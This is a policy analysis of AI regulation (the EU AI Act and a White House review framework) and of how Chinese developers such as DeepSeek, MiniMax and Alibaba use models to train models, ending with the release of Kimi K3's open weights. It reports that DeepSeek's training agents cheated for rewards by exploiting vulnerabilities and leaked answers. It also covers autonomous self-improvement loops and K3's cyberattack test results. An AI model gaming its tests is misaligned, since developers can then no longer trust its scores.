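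Signatories to the Code write a safety framework, define levels of risk, and test the model at set points during development as well as before release. They commit to continuing development only if they judge the risk acceptable. This commitment could stop a training run, but each company sets its own risk levels, and the Code does not limit how much of a company's research AI may do.

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral, but no Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and must find another way to show that it does. The Code's safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, so DeepSeek has little need to show compliance with those safety rules while its models stay below the threshold.

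The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It may demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Kazeeva notes that a 2026 amendment postponed much of the rest of the Act to 2027 and 2028, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on time.

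These powers work unevenly against foreign open-weight developers. The Commission could order DeepSeek to withdraw a model, but it could not recall the copies people already have. A fine threatens a company with European revenue or assets, but one that only gives away weights would likely lose, at worst, access to a market where it earns nothing.

### What the White House framework reviews

The American framework grew out of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order directs federal agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release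 it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it doesn't mention open weights.

The exemption comes from the framework itself, which the administration finalised in August. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The threshold for coverage is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly through people whom officials briefed.

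Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing several sources, reports that a model covered by the framework must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms. It also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. During the 30-day period, a covered model would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it.

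If that limit applies to the developer's own staff, it would work a little like the waiting period in Becker's bill, because a laboratory could not use the model freely in its research for a month. But officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, and by then a model may have spent months helping to build its successor.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the framework's exemption as covering open models from US companies, while other accounts take it to cover all open weights. The difference matters little for Chinese models, because the framework depends on companies wanting to be on good terms with Washington. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Alibaba's Qwen models or for Kimi K3,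 an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Restrictions on the use of Chinese models are a separate dispute and involve different legal tools.

The exemption may not last. In August, officials told companies they were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

### The dispute over the exemption

The White House has not explained the exemption. A likely reason, according to Tech Brew, is that a government review of a model's safeguards would achieve little, because anyone can strip them from downloaded weights, in some cases within minutes. Supporters of open models, including Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies, argue that free weights let businesses adapt AI cheaply and keep a few closed laboratories from dominating the market. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the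 administration seems to fear such an oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that open models should be reviewed, though he accepts that they are valuable and that banning them all would be a mistake. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and that decision alone would remove it from the review under the exemption for open-weight models.

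MacCarthy answers the point about safeguards by arguing that people can also remove them from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is true but not a very strong argument, because a company that serves a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off the customer. A better answer is that the executive order directs the government to measure what a model can do in a cyberattack, and evaluators can run that test on a version with the safeguards already removed. If the result is alarming, the government can warn the developer while the weights are still private. For an open model this is the last chance to do so, which is also why the AI Act calls for early notice.

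A harder objection is that a review matters little unless the government can act on a bad result. If Moonshot published a model that failed, an American ban would mostly stop law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that hosting sites and cloud companies are within reach of US law, so a ban would at least push a dangerous model out of ordinary use. But a ban is least likely to deter people determined to run a dangerous self-improvement loop, and MacCarthy concedes that companies and computers abroad are the real enforcement problem. MacCarthy would require companies to pass the review before selling in the United States, partly to gain leverage in talks with China. Like the EU's powers, this requirement would influence only companies that want access to the market.

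The secrecy of the American review makes all of this harder to judge. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan (2026) of *Fortune* that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A foreign government that wanted to match the review or recognise its results would not know what the review involved.

### A loop that never leaves the company

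Suppose the Hangzhou developer runs fifty rounds of autonomous successor training and keeps every model to itself. The AI Act doesn't apply, because the company has placed nothing on the EU market and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. A company might claim that exemption for a model used only for AI research, though it is debatable whether such commercial work counts as scientific.

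There is nothing to review under the American framework either, because its reviews start when a company volunteers a closed model close to release. This company has no such model and no reason to volunteer one.

Most of this gap would remain if the loop moved to Munich or San Francisco. A German company that kept its models private could rely on the same exemptions in the AI Act, and an American laboratory could decline to take part in the White House review. The gap exists mainly because both regimes are tied to release. A government could close that part of it at home by regulating training or internal use, as Khanna's bill and the SAFE draft would.

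The Act has some reach over a secret model that contributes to a public one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company places a model on the market when it uses the model internally for something essential to a product it offers in the EU. Lawyers could argue over whether generating another model's training data is essential in this sense. The compute rule is clearer, because the compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the total for the model trained on that data. If a secret model with 50 billion active parameters generated 100 trillion tokens for a public model, this alone would take 10^25 operations and bring the public model to the threshold, and any further training would take it over.

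The Commission would then be entitled to ask how the company made the public model, but it would depend heavily on the company's answer, because the logs are in Hangzhou. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe and could lose that business if it refused or lied, but a Hangzhou start-up with no European customers and no published model could ignore the request.

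## How DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax use models to train models

The fifty private rounds in Hangzhou were hypothetical, but Chinese developers already give their models much of the work in such a loop. DeepSeek and MiniMax describe this work in detailed technical reports, while Alibaba discloses less about its Qwen models. At all three companies, models help train other models by writing practice tasks, building the software to practise in, grading attempts or acting as teachers. People still set the goals and, as far as the companies describe it, decide what to train next. This information comes from the companies themselves, and they describe their methods more precisely than how much each one helped.

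### The tasks that DeepSeek's models write

After pre-training, DeepSeek improves a model largely through reinforcement learning, which makes the model's better attempts at a task more likely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the rule for what counts as better:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, mean(*R*) is the average reward of all attempts at the same task, and *A*ᵢ is the advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

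A developer therefore needs tasks that the current model solves some of the time, and harder ones whenever the model improves. People write such tasks slowly. DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, on about 85,000 tasks, and models helped create most of them.

About 25,000 of these tasks came from real problems in software projects on GitHub. An agent running on V3.2, presumably on earlier versions of the model, installed each project and ran its tests. Another 50,000 were search questions. One agent explored an obscure subject on the web and wrote a question with its answer, several others tried to answer it, and another checked all the answers. DeepSeek kept a question only if the first agent's answer was right and every other answer was wrong.

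A model created another 4,417 tasks and the environments in which they take place. An agent received a category, such as planning a trip, and an isolated computer with web search. It collected data on hotels, restaurants and attractions, stored them in a database, and wrote tools for looking things up. It then proposed an easy task, with a solution and a program to check solutions. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised the solution or the program. Once the solution passed, it made the task harder, adding tools where necessary.

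One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant and stays within spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a program can check one almost instantly. DeepSeek had V3.2 attempt each candidate task up to 100 times and dropped those it never solved, which left 1,827 task environments.

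DeepSeek tested whether the tasks were hard enough by giving 50 of them to V3.2-Exp, which had helped make them, and to three American models.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% | 74% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 62% | 82% |

The percentages are rough because they come from only 50 tasks, but they show that a model can write exercises for self-training that are too hard for it to solve. V3.2-Exp could do this because it built each answer along with the question.

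In a second experiment, DeepSeek tested whether training on invented tasks improves performance on other tasks. It took a version of V3.2 from before reinforcement learning and trained it only on the invented general tasks. The model's scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose tools were not in that training. Reinforcement learning on only search and coding tasks did not improve scores on the same benchmarks. DeepSeek switched off the model's long reasoning for this experiment, so the results do not show how much the invented tasks added to the finished V3.2. They are still good evidence that skills learned in an environment made by a model can carry over to other settings.

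### How DeepSeek merges many teachers into one model

For its next generation, V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then merged more than ten of them into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls the technique on-policy distillation. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the student model generates the text itself and is corrected, token by token, toward what the teachers would have produced. It therefore learns from the mistakes it actually makes.

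Training adjusts the student to minimise this quantity:

*L*(θ) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *D*(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ), summed over the teachers *i* = 1 … *N*

- θ stands for the student's weights, which training changes, and *N* is the number of teachers.
- π_θ is the set of probabilities that the student gives to every possible next token. π_Eᵢ is the same for teacher *E*ᵢ, reading the same text.
- *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when they agree exactly.
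- *w*ᵢ is the weight that DeepSeek gives to teacher *i*, usually according to its importance.

Suppose the student is answering "2 + 2" and assigns "4" and "5" probabilities of 50% each, while the mathematics teacher assigns them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. DeepSeek makes this comparison over its whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. An estimate based only on the token the student chose takes less computation, but it often made training unstable.

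All of this copying was between DeepSeek's own models, which is different from copying a rival's model. It also combined different skills, which V3.2 had done in a single stage of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also used V4 for some of the grading. Many tasks, such as writing a good essay, have no answer that a program can check. Developers used to collect large numbers of human ratings for such tasks and train a separate scoring model on them. DeepSeek instead gave V4 written scoring guides and trained the same network both to do the tasks and to grade the results. According to the report, this required "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". But because the same weights produce and grade the answers, the grader is likely to miss some of the model's errors, and with fewer human ratings, developers have fewer chances to notice them.

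### The pipeline behind V4.1-Flash

By September 2026, DeepSeek had stopped looking for better training algorithms, at least for the release described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The paper describes an unchanged post-training recipe and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to better synthetic tasks and environments. DeepSeek had noticed that its model was becoming able to construct its own training tasks, though far from perfectly, and decided to train that ability directly.

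For this purpose a task has three parts: a problem, an environment to work in, and a system that verifies the result. DeepSeek scores each task on difficulty and on correctness, meaning that the three parts fit together without serious flaws. Those scores then serve as the reward when it trains the model to build tasks. A coding task passes through these steps:

1. DeepSeek gathers raw material from public GitHub projects and from the coding sessions of employees and outside partners. It keeps the sessions that were very complex or that the model handled badly.
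2. An agent checks whether the project can run in an isolated container and whether a program could verify the work. It picks a starting point in the project's history and designs several demanding changes, with tests that should fail before the change and pass after it, and others that should pass throughout.
3. A second agent installs the software, writes the task description and test code, tries everything out, and deletes any traces that would give the solution away.
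4. Several other agents attempt the task.
5. An inspection agent studies the environment and the attempts. It looks for factual errors, tests that do not match the description, and ways to cheat.
6. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent fixes it, adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard, and sends it back to be checked again.

DeepSeek trains its model for office work on imitations of business software and on recreated situations in which employees reported that the model had failed. Every later training run produces new attempts at old tasks, which DeepSeek uses to audit the tasks again.

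DeepSeek trains the model on these tasks inside several scaffolds, including its own and Anthropic's Claude Code. A scaffold is the code that gives a model instructions and tools and feeds results back to it. When a run ends, DeepSeek averages the weights from several runs into one model, a technique called model merging, and starts the next run from that model. The last step is on-policy distillation, now with over 40 teacher models.

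The "essentially all" claim is plausible because the algorithms stayed the same, but the smaller experiment with V3.2 is the cleaner test. V4.1-Flash solves 74.2% of the problems in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 54.4% for its predecessor, V4-Flash. Part of that difference must come from the new model's better pre-training, which the claim does not cover. DeepSeek also scaled up the reinforcement learning, and scores kept rising as the runs went on, so the effects of better tasks and more training are hard to separate.

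The pipeline also needs a lot of hardware. DeepSeek ran millions of isolated containers at once and could fit a little over 2,500 on one machine, so two million would fill nearly 800 machines. These machines are separate from the AI chips used for training, so a rule that counted only AI chips would not cover this part of the loop. A student with 64 rented chips could not reproduce it at close to the same scale.

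An automatic loop at this scale still needed people to protect it. During training, DeepSeek often saw agents try to cheat for rewards by exploiting recently disclosed software vulnerabilities or getting answers that had leaked through a software package server. Agents also crashed their environments by accident, for example by deleting critical system files. DeepSeek tightened the restrictions on each container and counted crashes as failed attempts. Without such fixes, the next model would have learned to cheat for rewards.

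### What Alibaba discloses about Qwen

It is harder to tell how Alibaba uses models to train its recent Qwen models. Alibaba has kept the weights of its best Qwen models closed since late 2025, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Qwen3.7-Max as undisclosed. The newest research paper on the family, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), is about the design of the network.

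Alibaba's announcements suggest a similar approach to DeepSeek's. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* describes greatly increasing the number and variety of environments in which the model practises, continuing an approach from Qwen3.5, and compares this variety to that of text in pre-training. Performance improved steadily as the environments grew. The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code* notes that Alibaba reported all the results itself and devised some of the benchmarks. The 35-hour run in the headline improved code for Alibaba's own chip, which is AI development but involved no training.

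Qwen3, from 2025, is the most recent Qwen model for which details are available. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, which lists synthetic data among the sources of the model's 36 trillion tokens of pre-training text. Older Qwen models extracted and cleaned text from scanned documents for this dataset, and generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code.

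Alibaba also trained its small Qwen3 models from its large ones, a method it called strong-to-weak distillation. A small model first learned to imitate the large model's answers and then went through on-policy training. According to the Qwen3 report, for a student with eight billion parameters, this second step took about a tenth of the chip-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Others now use the same method on Alibaba's downloadable models. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to teach mathematics to students with 1.7 and 4 billion. *AgenticQwen* (2026) trains small models to use tools. Synthetic samples from one generator can become so alike that models stop learning from them, so it uses a generator that produces harder samples as training goes on.

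Strong-to-weak distillation does not improve the strongest model, which has no stronger teacher. DeepSeek's merging of specialists goes a little further because the merged model can combine skills that no single teacher had, but the specialists still had to learn from tasks.

### MiniMax M2.7 and the loop of 100 rounds

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, makes the strongest claims. It describes M2.7, announced in March 2026, as its first model to take part deeply in its own evolution. The claim covers several activities, and the model did much more in some than in others.

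MiniMax's data pipeline resembles DeepSeek's but involves more people. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes agents that turn GitHub projects and questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into tasks with tests. For tasks that require a complete application, human engineers write the templates, instructions and scoring guides. Models use these to generate many tasks, and an agent opens each finished application, presses the buttons and checks whether they work. For office work, MiniMax trains on examples from "a rotating set of strong teacher models", which may or may not be its own.

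The loop of more than 100 rounds was a separate experiment. According to MiniMax, an internal version of M2.7 tried, without human intervention, to improve a model's programming results by changing the scaffold around it. In each round it studied failed attempts, planned a change, edited the scaffold's code, ran the tests, compared the results, and kept or undid the change.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a notation that shows what such a loop leaves alone ("harness" is another word for scaffold). In round *k* the agent is

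*A*ₖ = (*M*, *C*ₖ)

where *M* is the model and *C*ₖ is the scaffold, made up of prompts, code, tools and the order of steps. If a change *c* passes the tests, the next agent is *A*ₖ with *c* added. If it fails, the next agent is the same as the last. *M* has no subscript because it never changes.

M2.7 searched for better sampling settings, such as the "temperature" that controls how random the model's choices are. It also wrote more specific guidelines for the work and added code that detects when the agent is stuck in a loop. The weights, training data and training method did not change, and people had chosen the goal.

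MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal tests but does not specify whether that means 30 percentage points or a relative rise, such as from 40% to 52%. The figure may also be inflated if the same tests were used to decide which changes to keep. If an agent solves about half of 200 test problems, chance alone moves its score by several points from run to run, so a change that makes no real difference will look like an improvement nearly half the time. Over 100 rounds, a loop can collect many such changes. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution* counts a change as a reliable improvement only if it raises the average result on the tasks users bring, which a test can only estimate. Outside measurements of M2.7 as a whole were mixed. VentureBeat reported that it scored eight points higher than M2.5 on a broad index of capability but fell from 12th to 19th place on an independent coding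 benchmark.

Another common claim is that M2.7 handled 30% to 50% of the work. VentureBeat applied the figure to the model's "own development workflow", but MiniMax was describing only the daily routine of its reinforcement learning team. A researcher there proposes an idea and discusses it with the agent, which then reviews the literature, prepares data, launches the experiment, reads the logs, fixes bugs and analyses the results. People step in for the critical decisions. MiniMax does not say whether the share counts hours, tasks or steps, but in any case M2.7 is acting as a very capable assistant in a project that people direct.

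MiniMax also entered M2.7 in 22 machine-learning competitions from MLE Bench Lite, a benchmark published by OpenAI. Each competition can run on a single mid-range chip and requires the contestant to prepare data, train a model and improve it. M2.7 had 24 hours, a simple scaffold, and a file of notes and self-criticism that it updated after every round. In the best of its three trials, it won 15 medals, nine of them gold. Its average medal rate was 66.6%, equal to Google's Gemini 3.1 and behind GPT-5.4 at 71.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 75.7%. M2.7 did train models without help in these competitions, but they were small models for narrow problems, not successors to M2.7.

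MiniMax presents this as a first step. It expects self-evolution to move gradually towards "full autonomy", in which data construction, training and evaluation run without human involvement.

MiniMax withheld M2.7's weights at first, which VentureBeat took as a sign that Chinese start-ups were turning to closed models, as their American rivals had. The company later published the weights, and its page for the model now includes instructions for downloading it and running it locally. Anyone can try the scaffold experiment with the same model, but they need their own scaffold and tests.

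### Xiaomi, Zhipu and Tencent

Other Chinese developers talk about self-training more than they document it. Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told a state-backed technology forum in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) quotes Luo as seeing "an implementable and actionable path" to it. The audience included many policymakers and investors, which is a reason to treat the remark as a statement of ambition.

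Zhipu's 2025 report on its GLM-4.5 model describes literal self-training. When reinforcement learning stopped producing gains, Zhipu had the improved model write new examples, used them to retrain the starting model, and began reinforcement learning again from the retrained model. Engineers decided when each round began.

The most autonomous design was R-Zero, published in 2025 by Tencent's AI laboratory in Seattle and American universities. It splits one model into a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger is rewarded most when the Solver's answers are least consistent, and the Solver learns from its own most common answer. The training uses no human examples. A small Qwen3 model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks. But the share of correct answers in the training data fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the questions got harder,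 so a longer loop would have trained on less and less accurate answers.

### Where each step falls between human-run and autonomous

The table adapts Chen and colleagues' three groups into a rough scale. "Assisted" means people make the main decisions, "audited" means people only audit an automatic process, and "closed" means AI also decides what to keep.

| Step | What AI does | What people do | Position |
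|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the next model | Little that the companies describe | Set goals, methods and budget | Human-run |
| MiniMax's reinforcement learning experiments | 30–50% of the workflow | Bring ideas, make critical decisions | Assisted |
| DeepSeek's merging of teachers | Compares the student with its teachers at every token | Choose teachers and data, change the recipe during the run | Assisted |
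| DeepSeek's task pipeline | Writes, builds, attempts, inspects and repairs tasks | Supply material, design rewards, stop cheating | Audited |
| Alibaba's chip code | Works for 35 hours by itself | Choose the problem | Closed, but trains nothing |
| MiniMax's competitions | Trains small models for 24 hours | Choose the contests, write the scaffold | Closed, but produces no successor |
| MiniMax's scaffold loop | Makes, tests, and keeps or undoes changes for over 100 rounds | Choose the goal and provide the scaffold | Closed, but leaves the weights alone |

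The order is clearer than the exact positions, some of which are debatable. For example, DeepSeek does not report how often an employee looks at a finished task, and "audited" may overstate the human oversight if nobody inspects the pipeline for days. The closed loops are short, cheap to run and narrow, while people still make decisions during the training of a company's main model.

### What counts as RSI

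None of these steps is RSI under the strict definition in Newsom's recommendations, which allows no human input. Even the scaffold loop doesn't qualify, because it leaves the model inside the scaffold unchanged.

A loose definition of RSI, such as a broad reading of Becker's bill, covers any process in which AI helps to build more capable AI. By that definition, all three companies would be doing RSI, and Alibaba would have been doing it since at least 2025.

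DeepSeek's task pipeline falls between the two and is hard to classify, because DeepSeek trains its model to build better training tasks. If V4.1-Flash builds better tasks than V4 did, and its successor learns more from them, then part of what Liu and colleagues call the improver is improving, even if engineers are still involved. DeepSeek's account of the pipeline includes no measurement of this, and its published scores measure only how well the model solves tasks, not how well it builds them. A regulator who wanted to know whether RSI had begun could ask DeepSeek to have two generations of a model build a thousand tasks each, train identical student models on the two sets, and compare the students' performance.

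The loose definition is seriously flawed because using synthetic data is ordinary practice everywhere. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026), a version of Meta's Llama model generates training data for smaller models in specialised fields where human-made examples are scarce. The gain was limited because noise in the synthetic samples diluted the better data. Nothing about this work is alarming, but a ban on AI helping to build AI would cover it.

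Narrowing the ban to models that *learn* to write training data does not help much. *Ask to Distill* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write the questions that best help a particular student learn from a particular teacher. When the question-writer started as a copy of the student, the student reached about 35% on a coding benchmark where its teacher scored 33.7%. A copy of the stronger teacher, without that extra training, wrote less useful questions. DeepSeek does broadly the same thing with V4.1-Flash, training a model to write exercises that it or similar models will learn from. The main differences are scale and purpose, and a legal definition that ignored both would treat a small academic experiment and a frontier pipeline alike.

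The objection defeats a loose definition, but a rule could set two narrower conditions, that the loop changes the weights of a general-purpose model and that AI decides, without a person, which version replaces the last. DeepSeek's pipeline meets the first condition and MiniMax's scaffold loop meets the second. Neither company describes a loop for its main models that meets both. A rule that required both would not cover ordinary synthetic data or, at present, either company. Requiring only the first would ban most post-training, while requiring only the second would ban agents that tidy up their own prompts.

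Most of the parts needed to trigger the narrow rule already exist. MiniMax's agent launches training experiments and, in the scaffold loop, decides which changes to keep. If MiniMax let the agent start a post-training run on its own model and adopt the result whenever the scores rose, the loop would meet both of the rule's conditions. The obstacle is that the scores may not be trustworthy. DeepSeek's agents broke into their own test environments to get their scores, which is a good reason to keep an engineer in the loop for now. That reason is commercial as well as safety-related, so it applies in Shanghai even without an American law, but it will weaken as the tests improve.

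## Kimi K3 and the attempts to keep foreign weights out

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 as an online service and promised to publish the weights on July 27. Until then, people could use the model but not download it. During this period, US officials threatened sanctions, and British and American government testers published a joint assessment. Moonshot released the weights on schedule. A government that wants to keep K3 out of self-improvement loops now has to deal with everyone who holds a copy.

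### What it takes to run K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about five times as many as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. Like DeepSeek's models, K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the server has to keep all the parameters loaded.

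At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can download in about three hours. Running the model is harder because the weights alone fill 18 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. In practice, an operator would use three servers with eight chips each. With the newest chips, one server is enough. Few hobbyists own such a machine, but many companies and universities do.

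The Berkeley student's 64 rented chips could therefore run K3. But retraining every weight by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 560 H100s for K3. The student could instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, which needs far less memory but limits how much the model can change.

People can also use K3 without owning chips. On the day of the release, Willison (2026) found seven providers offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Most charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Eight attempts at each of ten thousand programming problems, at 10,000 written tokens per attempt, would cost about $12,000 for the written tokens. The student could then train a much smaller model on the attempts that passed.

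Under Moonshot's licence, a company that sells models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. This requirement does not apply to the student.

### How far K3 trails the closed models

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in its first week, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building web pages and other things users see). The headline overstates the evidence. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that Moonshot itself said K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

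The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. In early 2026, before K3, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated that K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, was less impressed, because K3's preliminary and unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

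Most of this evidence fits a lag of four to seven months at release, which would mean that K3 matched closed models released between mid-December and mid-March. This timing matters because Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's research rose steeply only between March and August. That share also depends on tools and working habits, not just the models. But if the lag holds, open weights about as capable as Anthropic's August models will appear between December 2026 and March 2027.

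Open models may lag further behind closed ones in research skill than in test scores. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, put open models four to seven months behind on cyberattack tasks. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes the institute's finding that the gap was larger on another set of tests than on narrow cyber tasks, and suspects that open models generalise less well than they first appear to. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has a commercial interest in this view. Generalisation still matters here because AI research is full of unfamiliar problems.

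### What the British and American testers found

On July 23, the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their main finding was that K3 "performs significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models".

One test used 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model had to turn each one into a working attack and earned credit for the stages it reached. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model at cyberattacks, scored 24%. K3 never reached the last stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

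The testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone gives it access to the network and tells it to attack. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so a real company should be harder to break into.

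During the tests, K3's built-in safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development" or attacks on networks. Stronger safeguards would have given only limited protection, because people who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

The assessment is good evidence that K3 was not at the frontier in cyberattacks. It included few tests, and none measured how well K3 designs experiments or trains other models. A government that wanted to know what K3 adds to a self-improvement loop would have to measure that separately.

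### From Moonshot's upload to a private machine

Until July 27, only Moonshot controlled K3's weights. Beijing could have ordered the company to withhold them, while Washington could only threaten it. An order can still affect Moonshot's online service, updates and next model, but not the copies of K3 that others hold.

Moonshot published the files on Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page, where 230 people had signed up for an alert two days before the release. Hugging Face is an American company, so the US could order it to delete the page and refuse new uploads. Other sites that offer the same files, called mirrors, may be in countries that ignore the order. Alibaba runs a large hosting site in China, and file-sharing networks have no central operator to receive an order.

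Cloud providers are easier to regulate than file-sharers because they have offices, customers and bank accounts. The US government could order American providers to stop serving K3. Notebookcheck points out that many people outside the United States use Chinese models through American intermediaries. The order would affect them too, but they could switch to a provider elsewhere.

Modified copies are hard to define in a rule because users compress a model, train it further, merge it with another and rename it. A rule could cover any model that contains K3's weights or altered versions of them. A hosting site could often recognise such a model, because light further training changes most weights only slightly. But a company that sells a modified K3 as an online service doesn't show anyone the weights. The rule also wouldn't cover a small model trained on K3's answers, because it contains none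 of K3's weights.

Once K3 is on a private machine, officials can give orders only to the machine's owner. The machine can run the model without an internet connection, and officials would need a tip-off, a search or a careless publication to find it.

### Bans, purchasing rules and warnings

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a very broad ban in January 2025, days after the success of a DeepSeek model shook American technology stocks. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. It would also restrict joint AI research with Chinese institutions. Downloading K3 from a server in China would probably count as importing it. It is less clear whether the ban would cover copying the files from an American server. Congress has not passed the bill.

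The Trump administration considered narrower measures in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four:

- adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence
- an official security advisory about the laboratories
- an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
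- Commerce Department rules to keep Chinese open models out of domestic supply chains

Officials who wanted light regulation blocked all four ideas. By the time K3 appeared, some of those officials had left, and the ideas had resurfaced. Even so, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes an administration that wants to preserve open AI development while taking a hard line on China.

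The Entity List controls what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads published weights sends Moonshot nothing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls the idea of using export controls on imports "puzzling". Treasury sanctions, which Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July over the alleged copying of American models, could do more. K3's licence requires large cloud companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot before they sell the model, and American companies could not sign one if sanctions barred them from dealing with Moonshot. But smaller providers do not need an agreement, and Moonshot could remove the requirement for large ones.

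The supply-chain rules would fit imports best. In 2024 the Commerce Department used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. Antivirus software soon loses its value without updates, but downloaded copies of K3 would keep working as before.

Another proposal was to declare a national emergency and restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models. The emergency law has an exception for "informational materials", which helped TikTok and its users block a ban in court in 2020. It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as informational material.

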